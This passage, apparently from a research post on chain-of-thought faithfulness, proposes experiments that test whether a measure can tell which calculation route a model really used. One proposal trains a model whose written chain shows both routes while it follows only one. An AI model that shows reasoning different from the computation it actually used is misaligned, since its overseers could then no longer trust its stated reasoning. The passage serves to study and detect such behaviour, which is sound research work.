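The problems would also have to be easy because, if METR is right, a model that needs to write in order to calculate will usually show the calculation it used, and it would be hard to train it to show a different one. For harder problems, researchers could keep only the versions whose chains match their answers and test whether a measure scores each version's own chain higher than a valid chain from the other version.

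Training a model this narrowly may also make its route easier to detect than that of an ordinary model, which might combine methods, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when adding 36 and 59. One could make the test harder by training a single model to use Route A for blue pens and Route B for red ones, while its chain always shows both routes. The measure would then have to detect a change of route within one model without relying on differences in the written steps.
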